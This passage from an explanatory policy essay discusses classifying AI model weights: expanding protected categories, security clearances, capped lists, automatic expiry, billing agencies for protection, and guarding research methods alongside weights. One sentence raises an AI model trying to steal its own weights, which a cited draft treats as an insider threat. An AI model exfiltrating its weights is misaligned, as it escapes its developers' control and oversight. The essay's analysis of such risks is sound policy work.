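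The draft shows how the protected category can grow. Besides weights, it covers research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, material that goes into a protected model, and the answers that come out. Each addition is sensible; someone with enough answers could distil the model, for example. But together they cover much of the AI research that a rule about weights was supposed to leave alone, and the answers from AI agents could add hundreds of millions of records a year. The enclave partly solves this by keeping the weights behind a second security barrier.

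Thiergart and colleagues were unsure whether a private company could vet its staff well enough to stop the best spy agencies, and thought it might need government help. Classification would provide that help, but it would also bring delays, since a standard government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. Clearances also don't help against an AI model that tries to steal its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues' draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

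### Short lists and expiry dates

A law could also require officials to name each model they want to classify. Albert Narath's review group wanted a similar change to the law on nuclear information. Officials would have to give a reason for each model, and the thousands of experimental models that nobody named would stay unclassified.

A limit on the length of the list would force her to rank models. If the list had room for three, the company in the example would have at most 1,800 secret copies, and adding a fourth model would mean removing one. Officials could get around the limit by declaring exceptions, and the limit would be dangerous if four models really needed protection in the same month. It also wouldn't change how many people have access to each model.

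Nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until someone has tested it. RAND suggested that companies might apply strong protection by default to potentially risky models that no one had assessed. If testing took 90 days and a company finished six models a year, one or two models would be waiting at any time. Protecting them would be a far lighter burden than holding back every record of AI research for 90 days.

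The Trump administration has already used a short list to restrict who can use a model, though not to classify its weights. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to an approved list of roughly 20 customers, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI complied but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were choosing who got access without a law or any oversight. Restricting customers can stop a criminal from asking the model for help, but not a spy from copying the weights. Classifying a short list of weights would help against copying but not against criminal use, and Trahan's objection would apply to it too unless the criteria were public.

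Automatic expiry mainly removes old secrets. In the example it removes nine-tenths of them, if officials rarely extend the period. If they extended one model in ten to the full five years, the number of secret copies would rise from 1,800 to 3,420, because each extended model would stay secret ten times as long. Extending secrecy should therefore take more effort than letting it lapse. For example, a senior official could be required to write a new justification each time.

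Officials might accept the expiry of classification more readily for weights than for documents, because declassifying weights doesn't publish them. The company could keep guarding them as a trade secret. But it could also sell them abroad or post them online, and nobody can recall a file once others have downloaded it.

Keeping a model's weights secret for six months makes sense if the purpose is to keep a lead over rivals who are about to catch up, but not if the model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. An old model, like an old bomb design, could still be useful to terrorists. A better rule would set a fixed end date for secrecy meant to protect a competitive lead. Secrecy meant to contain dangerous abilities would end only after tests showed that an open model could do the same things or that defenders had fixed the weaknesses the secret model exploits.

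### Sending officials the bill

None of these designs gives an official a personal or budgetary reason to leave a harmless model unclassified. One remedy is to make the official's agency pay the company for the extra protection. If guarding one model to government standards cost $25 million a year, keeping it secret for five years would cost the agency $125 million, and the official would have to justify spending the money on that instead of other things.

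The nearest precedent is the charge for background investigations. Once agencies had to pay it, they asked the Office of Personnel Management for steadily fewer investigations. A charge for classifying weights should likewise reduce needless secrecy and encourage officials to let old secrets lapse, but it would not help them identify which models were dangerous. It could also lead an agency with a small budget to leave a very dangerous model unprotected, since most of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

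Congress could reduce that risk by paying for the first six months of classification from a central fund and charging the agency only for extensions. An official could then classify a new model quickly without worrying about the price, and her agency would pay only after she had time to find out whether the secrecy was worth it.

### What a narrow list may miss

Classifying only a narrow list of weights may protect the wrong thing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods and know-how behind the models. It too argues that some methods are worth more to a rival than any single model. Its example is a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have made every later model it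 built more useful.

They also cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing as the leader. Stealing the leader's current methods could close that gap, but stealing a two-year-old model would do little to narrow it. The eightfold gap is an upper limit on what theft could achieve, because researchers published many of those improvements and a rival could read about them.

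A thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, but can use stolen weights almost at once. It is therefore more urgent to keep weights than methods from criminals and small groups, though methods may be worth more to a large state that can train its own models. Guarding the weights also protects the methods a little, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

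The objection doesn't show that classification would protect the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found little relation between a method's value and how easy it was to protect. They recommend compartments that limit how many people know a complete method, because companies may not be able to rely on protecting a few obviously valuable secrets. At the highest security levels, this means isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversation, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding a file.

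A company can protect its model weights and its research methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that protects its weights at Level 4 and its methods only at Level 2, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. A government worried about a rival state might want more protection for a few methods, but it would have to know which ones mattered. That would be hard, because some methods lose their value within weeks while others keep it for years. If the government extended this protection to every promising method, it would soon cover most of the laboratory's work.
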